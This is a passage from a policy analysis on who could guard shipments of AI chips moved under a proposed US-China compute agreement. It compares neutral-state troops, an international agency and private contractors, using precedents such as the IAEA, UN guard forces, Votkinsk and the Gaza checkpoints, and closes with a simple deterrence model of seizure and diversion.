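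India is the most unfortunate loss from the pool, given its record in Korea. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes disagreement over the purpose of the partnership India joined. Some commentators saw a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, while the State Department had always presented the partnership as being about AI more broadly. Membership would be awkward for a neutral guard in either case. India also has a disputed border with China, where a clash in 2020 killed at least 24 soldiers.

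| Candidate | In its favour | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Large army; custody work in Korea | Its own AI ambitions | Pax Silica; border dispute |
| Singapore | Good working relations with both rivals | On the November licensing list | Pax Silica; visiting US warships |
| United Arab Emirates | Money; business ties with both | Past links with Chinese technology firms | US forces on its soil; San Francisco Declaration |
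| Brazil | Long peacekeeping experience | On the licensing list; close trade with China | Few obvious ones |
| Indonesia | Non-aligned; many peacekeepers | On the licensing list | Friction over fishing near the Natuna Islands |
| Switzerland | Permanent neutrality; still at Panmunjom | Few obvious ones | Close ties with Western economies |

Switzerland seems the best candidate in principle, but it would struggle to supply the guards. Its parliament normally has to approve any armed mission abroad that involves more than 100 soldiers or lasts over three weeks. Switzerland also has some stake in AI, since its national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and would be a monitored site under the MIRI draft.

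A poorer country with experienced peacekeepers and hardly any data centres might be a better choice. Nepal regularly has thousands of soldiers on United Nations missions and would struggle to power a stolen rack of chips. But it borders China and depends heavily on foreign aid, so a larger government could put pressure on it. No candidate clearly passes every test, so the rivals would have to decide which defects to accept, and either may prefer a neutral state that it can influence.

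### Pressure, withdrawal and temptation

Both rivals can punish a neutral state whose guards displease them. The November rule lets the US commerce secretary add countries to the licensing list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Under the same rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. A neutral state that reported an American violation might fear that its next chip order would be delayed. China can restrict trade too, and Singapore's experience with the Terrex vehicles shows how a customs case can carry a political message. Paying the guards from a joint fund would help a little, but it would not protect the rest of the neutral state's economy.

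A neutral state may also withdraw its guards without much warning. Austria had kept soldiers in the United Nations force on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, for almost four decades when Syrian rebels briefly captured a crossing there in June 2013. Austria announced the same day that it would withdraw its roughly 380 soldiers, more than a third of the force, and the first of them left within a week.

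If a neutral state withdrew its guards during a 120-day relocation, the trucks would have to wait or travel with host guards alone. The agreement could require 30 days' notice and keep a second neutral state ready, but it could not stop a parliament from recalling its soldiers. A more realistic rule would require the guards to stay with any truck already on the road until it reaches an approved site.

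The last danger is that the neutral state might keep the chips. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq flew more than 100 aircraft to Iran to save them from American bombing. Iran was officially neutral, but it had fought Iraq for most of the previous decade and believed Iraq owed it compensation. It kept most of the planes and put some into its own air force.

Neutral guards working in Ohio or Sichuan would find that hard to copy, because they would have to get the racks past the host's police and out of the country. The risk rises sharply if the chips cross the neutral state's own territory or stay there. That could happen if a government leaving the agreement sent its chips abroad, since a neutral country would be a natural destination. Thirty truckloads like the one in the earlier example would hold 43,200 H100-equivalents, about four times the size of Alps. They would draw about 29 megawatts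 and could reach the draft's training limit in under seven hours.

Storing the chips in a neutral country would also raise an American legal problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for chips in a data centre anywhere if they will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or just over half a truckload. A neutral host could therefore need US permission to let Chinese owners keep using their relocated chips remotely, unless the United States changed the rule when it joined the agreement.

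The simplest precaution is to route shipments around the guards' home country and never store chips there. If the parties need a depot in a neutral country, a different country should supply the guards, and observers from both rivals should live on the site.

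## Could an international agency supply the guards?

A neutral state's parliament can recall the soldiers it lends. An international agency would hire its own guards from many countries and forbid them to take orders from any government. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) in the MIRI draft is the obvious employer.

Inspecting, owning and guarding are separate powers, so an agency that inspects dangerous goods can't necessarily guard them. An inspector enters a site, counts what is there and reports. An owner decides where the goods go and has a legal claim against anyone who takes them. A guard tries to stop people from taking them. Existing agencies do a lot of inspecting, but they own very little and rarely guard anything.

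### Inspectors without guards

Under the IAEA's 1956 statute, inspectors may go at any time to any place where they need to account for nuclear material under safeguards. Host officials may accompany them but must not delay them. Inspectors report violations to the director general, who passes the reports to the board. The board can stop assistance, ask for materials back and report the state to the Security Council, but neither these measures nor the inspections involve force.

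The IAEA's statute defines "staff" to include guards, and it makes the agency responsible for protecting material in its possession against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure". Its drafters imagined the agency storing uranium that governments had handed over, but governments handed over very little, so the IAEA had almost nothing to guard.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has even less to do with guarding. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspectors and scientific, technical and other staff, but not for an armed force. One member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. Inspectors may then film the exits, log the traffic and check vehicles as they leave. The host can refuse a full search of a vehicle if it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that the vehicle is not involved in the suspected violation. The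 inspectors have no power to block the road. When Syria's chemical weapons were taken to port, the OPCW relied on others to guard them.

Scher and colleagues give the CTB a similar role. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, but the CTB would not own chips or command guards.

### Seizure as a warning

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 contains the most ambitious plan for an agency that would own dangerous technology. A board under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote it for a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that could make bomb material.

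*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone would fail, because finding an operation that shouldn't exist is much easier than proving that a lawful one is breaking the rules. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The MIRI draft applies the same logic to large chip clusters outside declared sites, but without international ownership.

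The board did not expect the Authority to keep control of its plants if the host country tried to seize them. It wrote that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". The board relied mainly on spreading the plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over the others. Seizure would also be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal", and the board thought that rivals would then have a year or more before the seized plants could produce enough weapons to influence a war.

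This reasoning works less well for chip sites. A seized data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 28 hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take around four months. How useful the warning is therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. The United States also has far more AI computing capacity than China, so it would have the advantage if each country seized everything on its own territory. Equalising their capacity would mean shipping American chips to China, which Congress would be very unlikely to approve.

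A token guard could still be quite useful for a single truck, though. A host that wanted the racks would have to take them from international officials, perhaps of several nationalities, and could not easily blame the loss on a clerical error. Other countries might also believe those officials more readily than an American accusing China or a Chinese official accusing the United States.

The Authority never came into being. When the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first.

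### Trygve Lie's United Nations Guard

Two years later the UN's first secretary-general, Trygve Lie, proposed something much smaller. The UN had no force to protect Count Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine during the first Arab-Israeli war, so Lie sent 51 members of its regular staff, most of them headquarters security guards. He had already suggested a larger force to the US secretary of state that May. According to *Creation of a United Nations Security Guard*, by the United States Mission to the United Nations, he had in mind 1,000 to 5,000 men, mostly from smaller countries.

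Members of the Zionist militant group Lehi murdered Bernadotte in Jerusalem on 17 September 1948. Eleven days later, the United Nations (1948) issued Lie's formal proposal, which cut the numbers to 300 permanent guards and 500 reservists who would live at home until needed. Both groups would carry pistols, rifles or light automatic weapons, but would have no power of arrest and would not keep public order. Lie put the cost at up to $4 million. He preferred fit men between 22 and 30 without dependents, partly because they would be cheaper.

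The guards would mainly protect UN staff, offices and papers. They could also protect places that a truce had made neutral, or supply lines, which is close to escorting a chip convoy. Lie argued that, legally, a government that admits a UN mission has implicitly accepted guards for the mission's own people and property, but that guarding anything else requires the government's explicit consent. Even then, the guards might need local permits for their weapons.

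The same distinction could apply to a chip agreement. A government that admits CTB inspectors might also have to accept bodyguards for them, but that would not mean it had agreed to let those bodyguards defend a cloud company's server racks.

The United States supported a force of 300 to 500, provided the UN recruited guards individually instead of borrowing national units. The Soviet Union opposed the force, although American diplomats had thought Moscow might agree because it had been trying to get Russian soldiers into the Palestine guard. According to the United Nations' *Two Hundredth Plenary Meeting* (1949), the Soviet delegate Yakov Malik argued that the UN Charter allowed only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, to have armed forces. He complained about the guard's four armoured cars and headquarters staff of about 60, and warned that the force could grow to several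 thousand.

Lie's plan went to a special committee by 47 votes to 6, according to the United Nations (1949). He then replaced it with a Field Service of up to 300 people, who would drive, run radios and protect UN missions, and a separate list of civilians who could observe truces. The new plan would cost less than $2 million a year. Another Soviet delegate still objected that the Field Service "would really be a military unit", in the words of a United Nations record. The United Nations (1949) reports that the Assembly nevertheless adopted a resolution on the plan in November, by 46 votes to 5 with 3 abstentions. The resolution only took note of what Lie intended to do, because the majority thought he already had the authority to hire such staff.

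Cutting the force from 800 to 300 did not win over the Soviet Union, because its main complaint was about who would command armed people. China could make the same complaint about CTB guards under an American director, as could the United States if the director were Chinese.

### The UN Guards in Iraq

Something like Lie's guard finally appeared in Iraq in 1991. Saddam Hussein's army had crushed a Kurdish uprising after the Gulf War, and American, British and French troops had occupied part of the north so that refugees could come home. The UN offered to send guards as those troops prepared to leave. A UN official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the guards would not be a police force or a military contingent and would not replace the coalition's soldiers.

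The first ten UN guards reached the northern Iraqi city of Dohuk on 19 May 1991, carrying handcuffs but no guns. Staffan de Mistura, the UN's representative there, said, "They are 10, but they will appear to be 100" (*10 U.N. Guards Take Up Posts in North Iraq*, Los Angeles Times, 1991).

Iraq had rejected Security Council Resolution 688, which insisted that it admit aid organisations, so the guards depended on a separate agreement with Baghdad. The secretary-general, Pérez de Cuéllar (1991), in *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991*, sent its text to the Security Council:

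- The force could have at most 500 guards, with no more than 150 in any one region.
- They could travel freely between the UN's relief posts.
- Some of them could carry pistols or revolvers, which Iraq would supply and the UN would approve.
- Iraq would appoint a liaison officer at each centre.
- The agreement would expire on 31 December 1991 unless the two sides extended it.

The government the Kurds feared most was to provide the guards' pistols, and it could send the guards home by not renewing the agreement.

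The guards depended on donations, which fell short within months. With too little money coming in and tours of duty ending, their number had fallen to about 360 by mid-December. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Gets Money for Guards in Iraq* (1991) reported that about $8 million from Germany, Britain, Luxembourg and Norway then kept the force going.

The agreement lapsed again in June 1992, and attacks on the guards and on aid workers increased that summer. The Independent reported in July that a grenade had badly injured two Austrian guards, that someone had blown up a UN vehicle, and that a gunman had shot a Fijian guard dead that month as he slept. In August an attacker severely wounded a Swedish guard while a UN envoy was in Iraq trying to negotiate a new agreement, which the Iraqi government refused to sign. The Independent also reported that a gunman fired at close range on a guard outside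 the Baghdad hotel that UN weapons inspectors used.

Kurdish politicians blamed the Iraqi government, though most of the attackers were never identified. The number of UN and aid staff in the country fell from more than 1,000 to just over 200. By late October Iraq had signed a new agreement, which a British minister welcomed (Hansard 1992), but it expired in March 1993. Iraq then made visas hard to get and limited where the guards could work, according to Human Rights Watch (1994).

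The most useful episode for chip shipments is from December 1992, when the UN suspended its convoys through Iraqi lines to the Kurdish areas because of bombs on several relief trucks. Many suspected the Iraqis of planting them. Baghdad then agreed to let a UN guard ride on each truck, and The Independent expected the convoys to restart. A guard with a pistol could not have fought the Iraqi army at a checkpoint, but could watch the truck while soldiers handled its papers. Anyone who planted a bomb would also now risk killing a UN official.

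Baghdad made that concession just after an American fighter shot down one of its aircraft. Coalition planes were also patrolling northern Iraq, so the lightly armed guards had powerful military backing, which a chip agency would lack on American or Chinese soil.

### Ownership as protection

An agency can also protect a shipment by owning it. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, UN property is immune from search, requisition and confiscation "wherever located and by whomsoever held". Goods for official use are exempt from customs duties and import and export restrictions. The United States and China have joined the convention. A 1959 agreement gives the IAEA's property similar protection.

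This would be a good answer to a customs officer with a detention order. If the UN had owned the Terrex vehicles in Hong Kong, it could have cited a written rule instead of arguing about the customary law on state property.

The wording protects the UN's property even when someone else is holding it. CTB guards would normally be holding chips that companies still owned, which the wording does not clearly protect. Putting an agency officer in the cab would therefore not by itself make the cargo immune.

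The IAEA's uranium fuel bank shows how an international agency can own material without supplying the guards. The bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the kind most power stations use, for countries that can't buy fuel because of a political dispute. It sits in a metallurgical plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan and cost about $150 million, nearly all from donors. The agency received 32 cylinders from a French company in October 2019 and another 28 from Kazakhstan's state uranium company that December, for a total of about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

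The French uranium crossed Russia by train under a transit agreement the IAEA had negotiated with Russia. The IAEA owns the uranium and decides who can have it, but it sent no guards of its own. Governments along the route were responsible for the cargo's security on their territory, and Kazakhstan is responsible for security at the storage site.

The fuel bank is an easy case, because Kazakhstan wanted to host it and already had plenty of uranium. Low-enriched uranium also needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. For the same reason, Lilienthal's board had recommended keeping stocks in a form that was hard to misuse. Chips could also be made harder to misuse in transit by sending the network switches that connect the racks on a different truck, though a state could probably replace the switches.

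Buying chips would cost far more than buying fuel. At $45 million per truckload, the 1,200 loads in the earlier example would come to $54 billion for one country. A cheaper option is for the agency to take title to the chips when the truck leaves and transfer it back on arrival. Lenders would need to agree, since some data-centre companies have borrowed against their chips. If a truck disappeared on the way, the agency would have lost its own property and might owe the former owner $45 million. Member governments would have to guarantee such losses, because an agency with a modest budget could not cover more than a few of them.

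### Crossing the front line at Zaporizhzhia

IAEA staff have already made dangerous journeys between two warring armies. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, in March 2022. That September, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, led a team across the front line, and some members stayed to monitor the plant. After that, a new team replaced the previous one every few weeks.

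The staff are unarmed. Ukrainian forces escorted them to the front, and Russian forces met them on the other side. Each crossing therefore needed both armies to stop shooting on the same road at the same time and to make sure their own units knew about it.

On 10 December 2024, during one of these rotations, a drone hit the back of an IAEA vehicle and wrecked it. Nobody was hurt. Ukraine and Russia blamed each other. The vehicle's armour probably helped more than a rifle would have, but armour and promises from both governments had not kept the route safe.

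The next dispute was over the route. Fighting stopped a planned rotation in February 2025, each side again blamed the other, and the team at the plant had to stay weeks longer than scheduled. In early March its replacements arrived through Russian-held territory for the first time. Grossi's first concern was getting his staff in and out safely, but Ukraine protested that the route violated its sovereignty, since entering from the Russian side could look like accepting Russia's claim to the area.

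A chip agency might face the same choice if a border were disputed or a government demanded that convoys use its preferred road. The safest route can be politically unacceptable to a party whose cooperation the agency needs.

The IAEA later persuaded both armies to hold their fire so that crews could repair the plant's power lines. The plant had lost all outside power on 23 September 2025 and was relying on diesel generators to cool its reactors. Crews worked on damaged lines on both sides of the front under local ceasefires, and power returned after a month. Neither government wanted a nuclear accident, which gave the agency more influence than its unarmed staff would have had otherwise. It would have less influence over a government that wanted the chips.

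### What a chip agency would need

The CTB would have to find many guards quickly, possibly for only four months. The neutral-state example needed perhaps 2,000 guards to cover the United States and China. That is nearly as many people as the whole IAEA, which has about 2,500 staff. If each guard cost $200,000 a year, including transport and insurance, the force would cost $400 million for a full year.

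An agency that hired all the guards directly would have to recruit and vet 2,000 people before the first shipment, then dismiss most of them when the relocations ended. Borrowing police from member states would be faster, but borrowed officers have careers to return to, which makes them more likely to listen to their own governments. The IAEA statute forbids staff to take outside instructions and forbids members to influence them, but these bans are hard to enforce. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The Chinese government would surely remember this if any of the guards were American.

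Arming them would take time too. The United Nations' *Arming of Security Personnel* (2016) treats the host government as the main protector of UN staff. If the host can't manage, the UN may turn to peacekeepers, guard units from member states or private security companies, and it considers arming its own field security staff only when those options are unavailable or insufficient. A senior official in New York must approve each armed person by name, along with the weapon and the place. Security advisers may recommend approval for at most three months at a time, less than the MIRI draft's 120-day consolidation period. The CTB could write looser rules for itself, but the UN is cautious because guns can make aid workers look like combatants and an untrained guard may shoot the wrong person.

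Guards also need backup when they are outnumbered. On an American or Chinese road, the only force that could arrive in time would belong to the host country. The agency could rely on that force against criminals, but not against the host's own soldiers. To provide its own backup, the agency would have to base a quick-reaction force with helicopters throughout both countries, which neither government is likely to permit.

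The American and Chinese vetoes over the CTB's decisions would be a serious problem in an emergency. They may be tolerable when the CTB approves a transfer two weeks ahead, but a convoy commander can't wait for both governments to agree on how to handle a roadblock. The IAEA is a better model for daily operations. Its director general runs the staff under a board that decides most questions by simple majority, with no vetoes.

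Washington and Beijing might refuse to let a majority direct armed people on their soil. As a compromise, both could approve standing orders before the programme starts, and the agency's director could carry them out without further votes. Either government could veto a change to the orders, but the guards would then continue to follow the existing ones.

Host consent would have to last longer than it did in Iraq, where Baghdad gained leverage every time an agreement ran out. The chip treaty could make consent last as long as a country's membership, including the 12 months after it gives notice to leave. The treaty would also need to explicitly authorize the guards to protect the cargo and specify what they may carry.

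Taiwan could be the hardest place to get consent for armed guards. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so many new shipments would begin there. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China could object that the agency was treating it as a state by asking Taipei to admit armed staff. Taipei would refuse if the agency asked Beijing instead. The agency might avoid the question by having Taiwanese police guard the chips as far as the airport and its own staff take over after the flight lands elsewhere.

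## What changes if the guards are private contractors?

The CTB could pay security companies to supply the 2,000 guards instead of recruiting them itself. These companies already protect banknotes, mines and merchant ships, so they have trained people, vehicles and insurance. Their guards don't serve in any country's military, which makes them easier to admit than foreign soldiers. The contract expires when the relocations end.

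But private guards have no public authority and usually no immunity. They can't close a road or order a van to pull over, and a prosecutor who thinks a shot was a crime can put them on trial. The insurance also has limits. It pays the owner for a stolen truckload but doesn't recover the chips, and standard cargo policies exclude seizure by a government unless the owner buys extra cover.

### Who signs the contract?

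The owner of the chips could hire the guards, as cloud companies already do for their data centres. A 1993 federal statute makes this fairly easy in the United States. It allows armoured-car crews with a weapons licence from their home state to carry guns in other states while protecting money and other very valuable goods, which probably include a $45 million load of chips. But the owner is one of the parties that the agreement is meant to check, and if it wanted to keep a few racks off the register, the only witnesses would be guards on its payroll.

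A government could hire private contractors, but its rival would then see them as that government's guards, often rightly. In China, a company that provides armed escorts must be at least 51 per cent state-owned. Beijing would have to change its rules before a truly private company could provide armed guards on Chinese roads.

The CTB is the best client of the three because it has the least to gain if a truck goes missing. But it can't license anyone to carry a gun, so its contractors would still need permits from the host state unless the agreement provided otherwise.

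### Two prosecutions in India

Two cases from the years when shipowners were hiring guards against Somali pirates show how much an employer can matter.

On 15 February 2012 the Italian tanker *Enrica Lexie* was off the coast of Kerala, outside India's territorial sea, with Italian navy marines aboard. A small Indian fishing boat approached and did not respond to warnings. The marines took the crew for pirates and opened fire, killing two fishermen. India prosecuted two of the marines, and its courts refused to recognise their immunity.

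Italy took the case to arbitration in 2015. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The "Enrica Lexie" Incident* (2020), the tribunal decided by three votes to two that the marines were immune and that India had to end the prosecution. Italy had promised to resume its own criminal investigation, and the tribunal decided that it owed India compensation for the deaths, the damage to the boat and the harm to its crew.

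The *Seaman Guard Ohio* belonged to an American company, AdvanFort, and supplied private guards to merchant ships. The Indian Coast Guard stopped it near the port of Tuticorin on 12 October 2013, while a local boat was delivering diesel to it. It carried ten crew, 25 guards (mostly Estonian and British) and more than 5,000 rounds of ammunition. Although nobody had fired a shot, a court sentenced all 35 men to five years in prison for weapons offences in January 2016, according to DW's *India frees crew from US anti-piracy ship* (2017).

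An appeal court acquitted them in November 2017. Sebastian (2017), in *Madras HC Acquits 35 Crew Members Of Anti-Piracy Ship*, sets out the grounds:

- Prosecutors had not proved that the ship was inside Indian waters.
- Even if it was, it had run out of fuel and provisions, and the right of innocent passage allows a ship in distress to stop.
- India's Arms Act exempts weapons that are part of a ship's ordinary equipment.

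The marines killed two people and escaped trial in India because they worked for a navy, while the private guards had to win their case on the facts. If the guards had been Estonian marines, Estonia could at least have argued that India had no right to try them and could have brought its own case against India, neither of which AdvanFort could do.

Working for a state helped the marines less in practice than on paper. One went home in 2014 for medical treatment, but the other had to stay in India until 2016, about as long as the private guards were there. The award came four years after that. Immunity didn't free the ship either, as India kept the *Enrica Lexie* until May 2012 and the tribunal rejected Italy's complaint about that. A cargo of chips aboard would have been stuck for nearly three months.

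The ruling may also be less helpful on land. India argued that officials lose their immunity when they cause deaths or injuries in the country that wants to try them. A note on the case in the American Journal of International Law, *In re Arbitration Between the Italian Republic and the Republic of India*, explains that the tribunal limited this exception to acts an official commits while inside that country. The marines had fired from an Italian ship at sea. Soldiers on a truck in Ohio would be on American soil, so even they would be unwise to rely on the ruling without a status agreement.

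### The contractors at Votkinsk

Private employees can also have immunity if a treaty grants it. Most of the American inspectors outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk worked for the Hughes Technical Services Company. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the inspections for the US, gave Hughes a $1.8 million contract because it wanted to keep its own staff small. Hughes supplied up to 23 of the 30 people on the site, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. Military officers commanded them.

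The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, defined an inspector as a person on an agreed list. Anyone on the list had a diplomat's immunity from prosecution, whoever paid their salary. The host had 20 days to reject a name, and could have inspectors removed if it determined that they had broken the rules or committed a crime. A chip agreement could treat contractors the same way, though governments would probably be slower to give immunity to armed guards.

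The officers were essential during the X-ray dispute of March 1990. Soviet officials decided to move an unscanned railcar that the Americans had been watching for eight days. The site commander, an army lieutenant colonel, declared that the United States had been denied its treaty rights and ordered photographs. Hughes staff could run the equipment, but a formal protest to another government had to come from an official. A convoy guarded by contractors would need an official for the same reason.

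Hughes also deployed more slowly than contractors are supposed to. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, the company won the contract that month, and its first staff reached Votkinsk in mid-August. Government teams did the work until then. The Hughes staff finished their on-site training in mid-September, about 106 days after the treaty took effect. On the MIRI draft's 120-day timetable, they would have been ready two weeks before the deadline. The CTB would have to hire its contractors before the agreement took effect, or get a longer deadline.

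Contractors were still helping to run the Votkinsk post under START, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the monitoring continued until that treaty expired in December 2009. But Votkinsk is evidence about observers rather than guards, because nobody there had to defend a missile.

### A checkpoint both sides accepted

The best evidence that enemies will tolerate private contractors comes from Gaza. In January 2025, Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire that let displaced people return to northern Gaza. To stop weapons going with them, Israel first demanded that its own troops run a checkpoint in the Netzarim corridor, which cuts Gaza in half, but diplomats from the United Arab Emirates suggested contractors, according to JNS. Axios' *U.S. private security contractors will operate key Gaza checkpoint* (2025) reports that the United States, Egypt and Qatar chose three companies,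 with the consent of both Israel and Hamas.

Drivers first waited at a Hamas police post about 300 metres from the contractors' checkpoint in Gaza. Contractors then scanned and inspected each vehicle, which could take 40 minutes, while Israeli soldiers watched from a distance, according to All Israel News. The mediators paid for about 100 Americans to work there. Ynetnews' *US security firm in Gaza stops fake UN vehicle at checkpoint* reports that they caught at least one fake UN vehicle.

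The contractors' job was deliberately limited to checking northbound vehicles, and people on foot walked through unchecked. A Palestinian official told Reuters reporters Landay and Roston that the Americans had to avoid contact with residents. Both sides wanted the traffic to move and neither would accept the other's soldiers, which is roughly the position the United States and China would be in over a chip convoy.

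Some of the private guards may have been soldiers. Ynetnews describes an Egyptian security company at the outer perimeter, but an Egyptian source told Landay and Roston that the Egyptians at the checkpoint were special forces. Israel and Hamas may have known this and not minded, but Congress would probably object if contractors on an American highway turned out to be serving Chinese soldiers.

Contractors at this level are expensive. UG Solutions, one of the American firms, offered its recruits at least $1,100 a day for work in Gaza. At that rate, 2,000 guards would cost $264 million in pay over 120 days, about twice what the agency's own guards would cost over the same period at $200,000 a year. Contractors would charge less in Ohio because the work is safer, but they would not clearly be cheaper than the agency's own guards.

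The arrangement also ended as soon as one side stopped wanting it. Israel resumed the war on 18 March, and the checkpoint closed after about seven weeks of operation.

### The same firms at the food sites

By the end of May, two of the companies were working in Gaza again, for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), which distributed food with American and Israeli backing. The Intercept (2025) identifies Safe Reach Solutions as GHF's lead contractor. UG Solutions supplied guards for GHF's four sites, which were in areas where Israeli troops operated.

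By 13 July, the UN human rights office had recorded the deaths of 875 people trying to get food, 674 of them near the foundation's sites, according to UN News' *Gaza* (2025). The foundation called earlier UN figures "false and misleading", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN reports 798 deaths near Gaza aid hubs in 6 weeks* (2025). Until 16 July, it denied that any deadly incident had happened at its sites. That day, it acknowledged that 20 people had died in a crush and blamed agitators linked to Hamas.

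Responsibility for the shootings is still in dispute. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed ten witnesses, including a former UG Solutions contractor, and accused Israeli forces of killing people who were seeking food. The Israeli military said its troops had fired warning shots at people who approached them. Airwars (2025), which tracks civilian deaths in war, names both the Israeli military and American contractors as involved in an incident at one site that reportedly killed at least 24 people. The foundation denied that anyone had fired on civilians at its sites. The UN counts deaths by place, so its figures can't show how many, if any, the contractors caused.

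Chip convoys would be more like the Netzarim checkpoint than the food sites, which drew hungry crowds and had no agreement between the warring parties behind them. But the dispute over who fired could easily recur if contractors travel beside the host's police. If somebody dies, each group can blame the other, so both would need cameras whose recordings go straight to the CTB.

Holding a company to account can also be hard. In October 2025, Wyoming dissolved Safe Reach Solutions, which was incorporated there, because it had no registered agent, the person who receives legal papers for a company. The company called this a clerical error and kept working, The Intercept reported. The parties to a chip agreement should check that a firm has an address and assets before they rely on being able to sue it.

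### Rules for private guards

Governments have written rules for private security companies, but there is little to enforce them. The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) contains the best-known set, which 17 governments, including the United States and China, completed in September 2008. It restates existing law on private military and security companies in armed conflict and adds good practices that no state is obliged to follow. A peacetime chip convoy would fall outside its main scope, although the governments thought the practices could be useful in other situations.

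The document divides responsibility between the state that hires the company, the state where the guards work and the state where the company is based. A government that hires a company is responsible for what the guards do only if it does more than hire them, such as giving them official powers or actually directing the conduct in question. A government that wanted a truckload of chips to go missing could therefore avoid putting its instructions in writing and blame the company.

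Several of the good practices would suit a chip contract. Clients should investigate a company's owners and its record on bribery, ask for a financial bond, and keep the right to remove individual guards. Guards should use force only to defend themselves or others.

The United Nations' *Armed Private Security Companies* (2012, revised 2023) is stricter but applies only to companies that work for the UN. Officials may consider armed contractors only when the host government, other member states and the UN's own security staff cannot provide adequate protection. The head of UN security must approve the idea before anyone approaches a company. The company's rules on using force must be at least as strict as the UN's, and at shared UN sites officials must review its performance every month.

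The CTB could not copy this policy unchanged. The American and Chinese governments are able to guard a truck, so contractors would almost never qualify. A chip agency would instead hire contractors because the host is the party most likely to steal the chips.

The UN can cancel a contract or discipline its own staff, but neither it nor the governments that met at Montreux, as a group, can put a guard on trial. Krahmann (2014), in *The UN Guidelines on the Use of Armed Guards*, thought that the UN's rules could raise standards across the industry but needed a wider scope and better enforcement. For now, a guard can be prosecuted only if some country has jurisdiction and is willing to use it. For a chip convoy, the host country would have the clearest jurisdiction.

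### What a contract can't prevent

The main reason to use a contractor is that the client can punish it. The CTB could dismiss a company that lost a truck, sue it and refuse to hire it again, none of which it could do to the Chinese armed police or the US Marshals. It could also demand a bond, though probably not for the full value of the cargo. In the earlier example, 50 crews are on the road at once in one country. If half are returning empty, the loaded trucks carry over $1.1 billion of chips, which is more than most security firms could guarantee.

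These penalties fall on the company, but a thief needs to bribe only its employees. Offering each member of a 12-person crew 120 days' pay at the Gaza rate would cost about $1.6 million, less than 4 per cent of the truckload's value. None of the cases above involved a bribed guard, and soldiers would be cheaper to bribe because they earn much less. But soldiers who take a bribe risk a military trial and the loss of their career, while a contractor on a four-month job may not expect to work for the same employer again.

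An intelligence service could get its own people hired as guards. A company that needs hundreds of guards within weeks will struggle to check them all, especially if it uses subcontractors. The Montreux practice of investigating a firm's owners might reveal a front company, but not an individual guard who works for an intelligence service. The CTB could reduce the danger by assigning crews at random shortly before departure, so that no guard knows in advance which truck they will be on.

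Contractors must obey the local police, so a host government can remove them from a shipment without bribing or infiltrating anyone. An officer can tell them to leave the truck, and an official can cancel the company's licence the night before a shipment. Immunity like that of the Hughes staff at Votkinsk would protect the guards from prosecution but would not give them any right to keep the chips.

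The contract should therefore say that a company owes nothing for a truck it surrendered on official orders if its guards reported the order immediately. Otherwise, a firm facing a $45 million claim would have a strong reason to tell the CTB that the truck had broken down.

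## How does each choice change the risk of seizure or diversion?

A government or gang that wants a truckload of chips has to weigh what it would gain against what it might suffer for taking them. A simple model of that choice helps to compare the five kinds of escort. The taker gains from trying when

v(1 − r) > qL

where

- v is the load's value to the taker;
- r is the chance that someone recovers or disables the chips before the taker can use them;
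- q is the chance that someone notices the taking and correctly identifies who did it;
- L is the cost that others then impose on the taker, such as sanctions, retaliation or prison.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected penalty. Both need the same unit, so v is 100 here and L is measured against it. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

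Suppose r is 0.2 and L is 200. The expected gain from secret diversion is then 80. The expected penalty is 60 if q is 0.3 and 180 if q is 0.9, so the taker expects to come out ahead only at the lower value. The break-even value of q is 0.4, so an escort who raises q from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the taker's decision, while one who raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 only adds a safety margin.

In an open seizure everyone can see who has the chips, so q is close to 1 and deterrence depends on r and L. A penalty of 200 is more than enough to deter a seizure. But a government that can veto United Nations sanctions might expect a penalty of only 50. It would then gain from openly seizing the shipment unless r were above 0.5, and extra witnesses would not change that.

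Secret diversion depends mainly on q. When q is low, chips can be smuggled, as Nvidia chips have been into China. Huawei also allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

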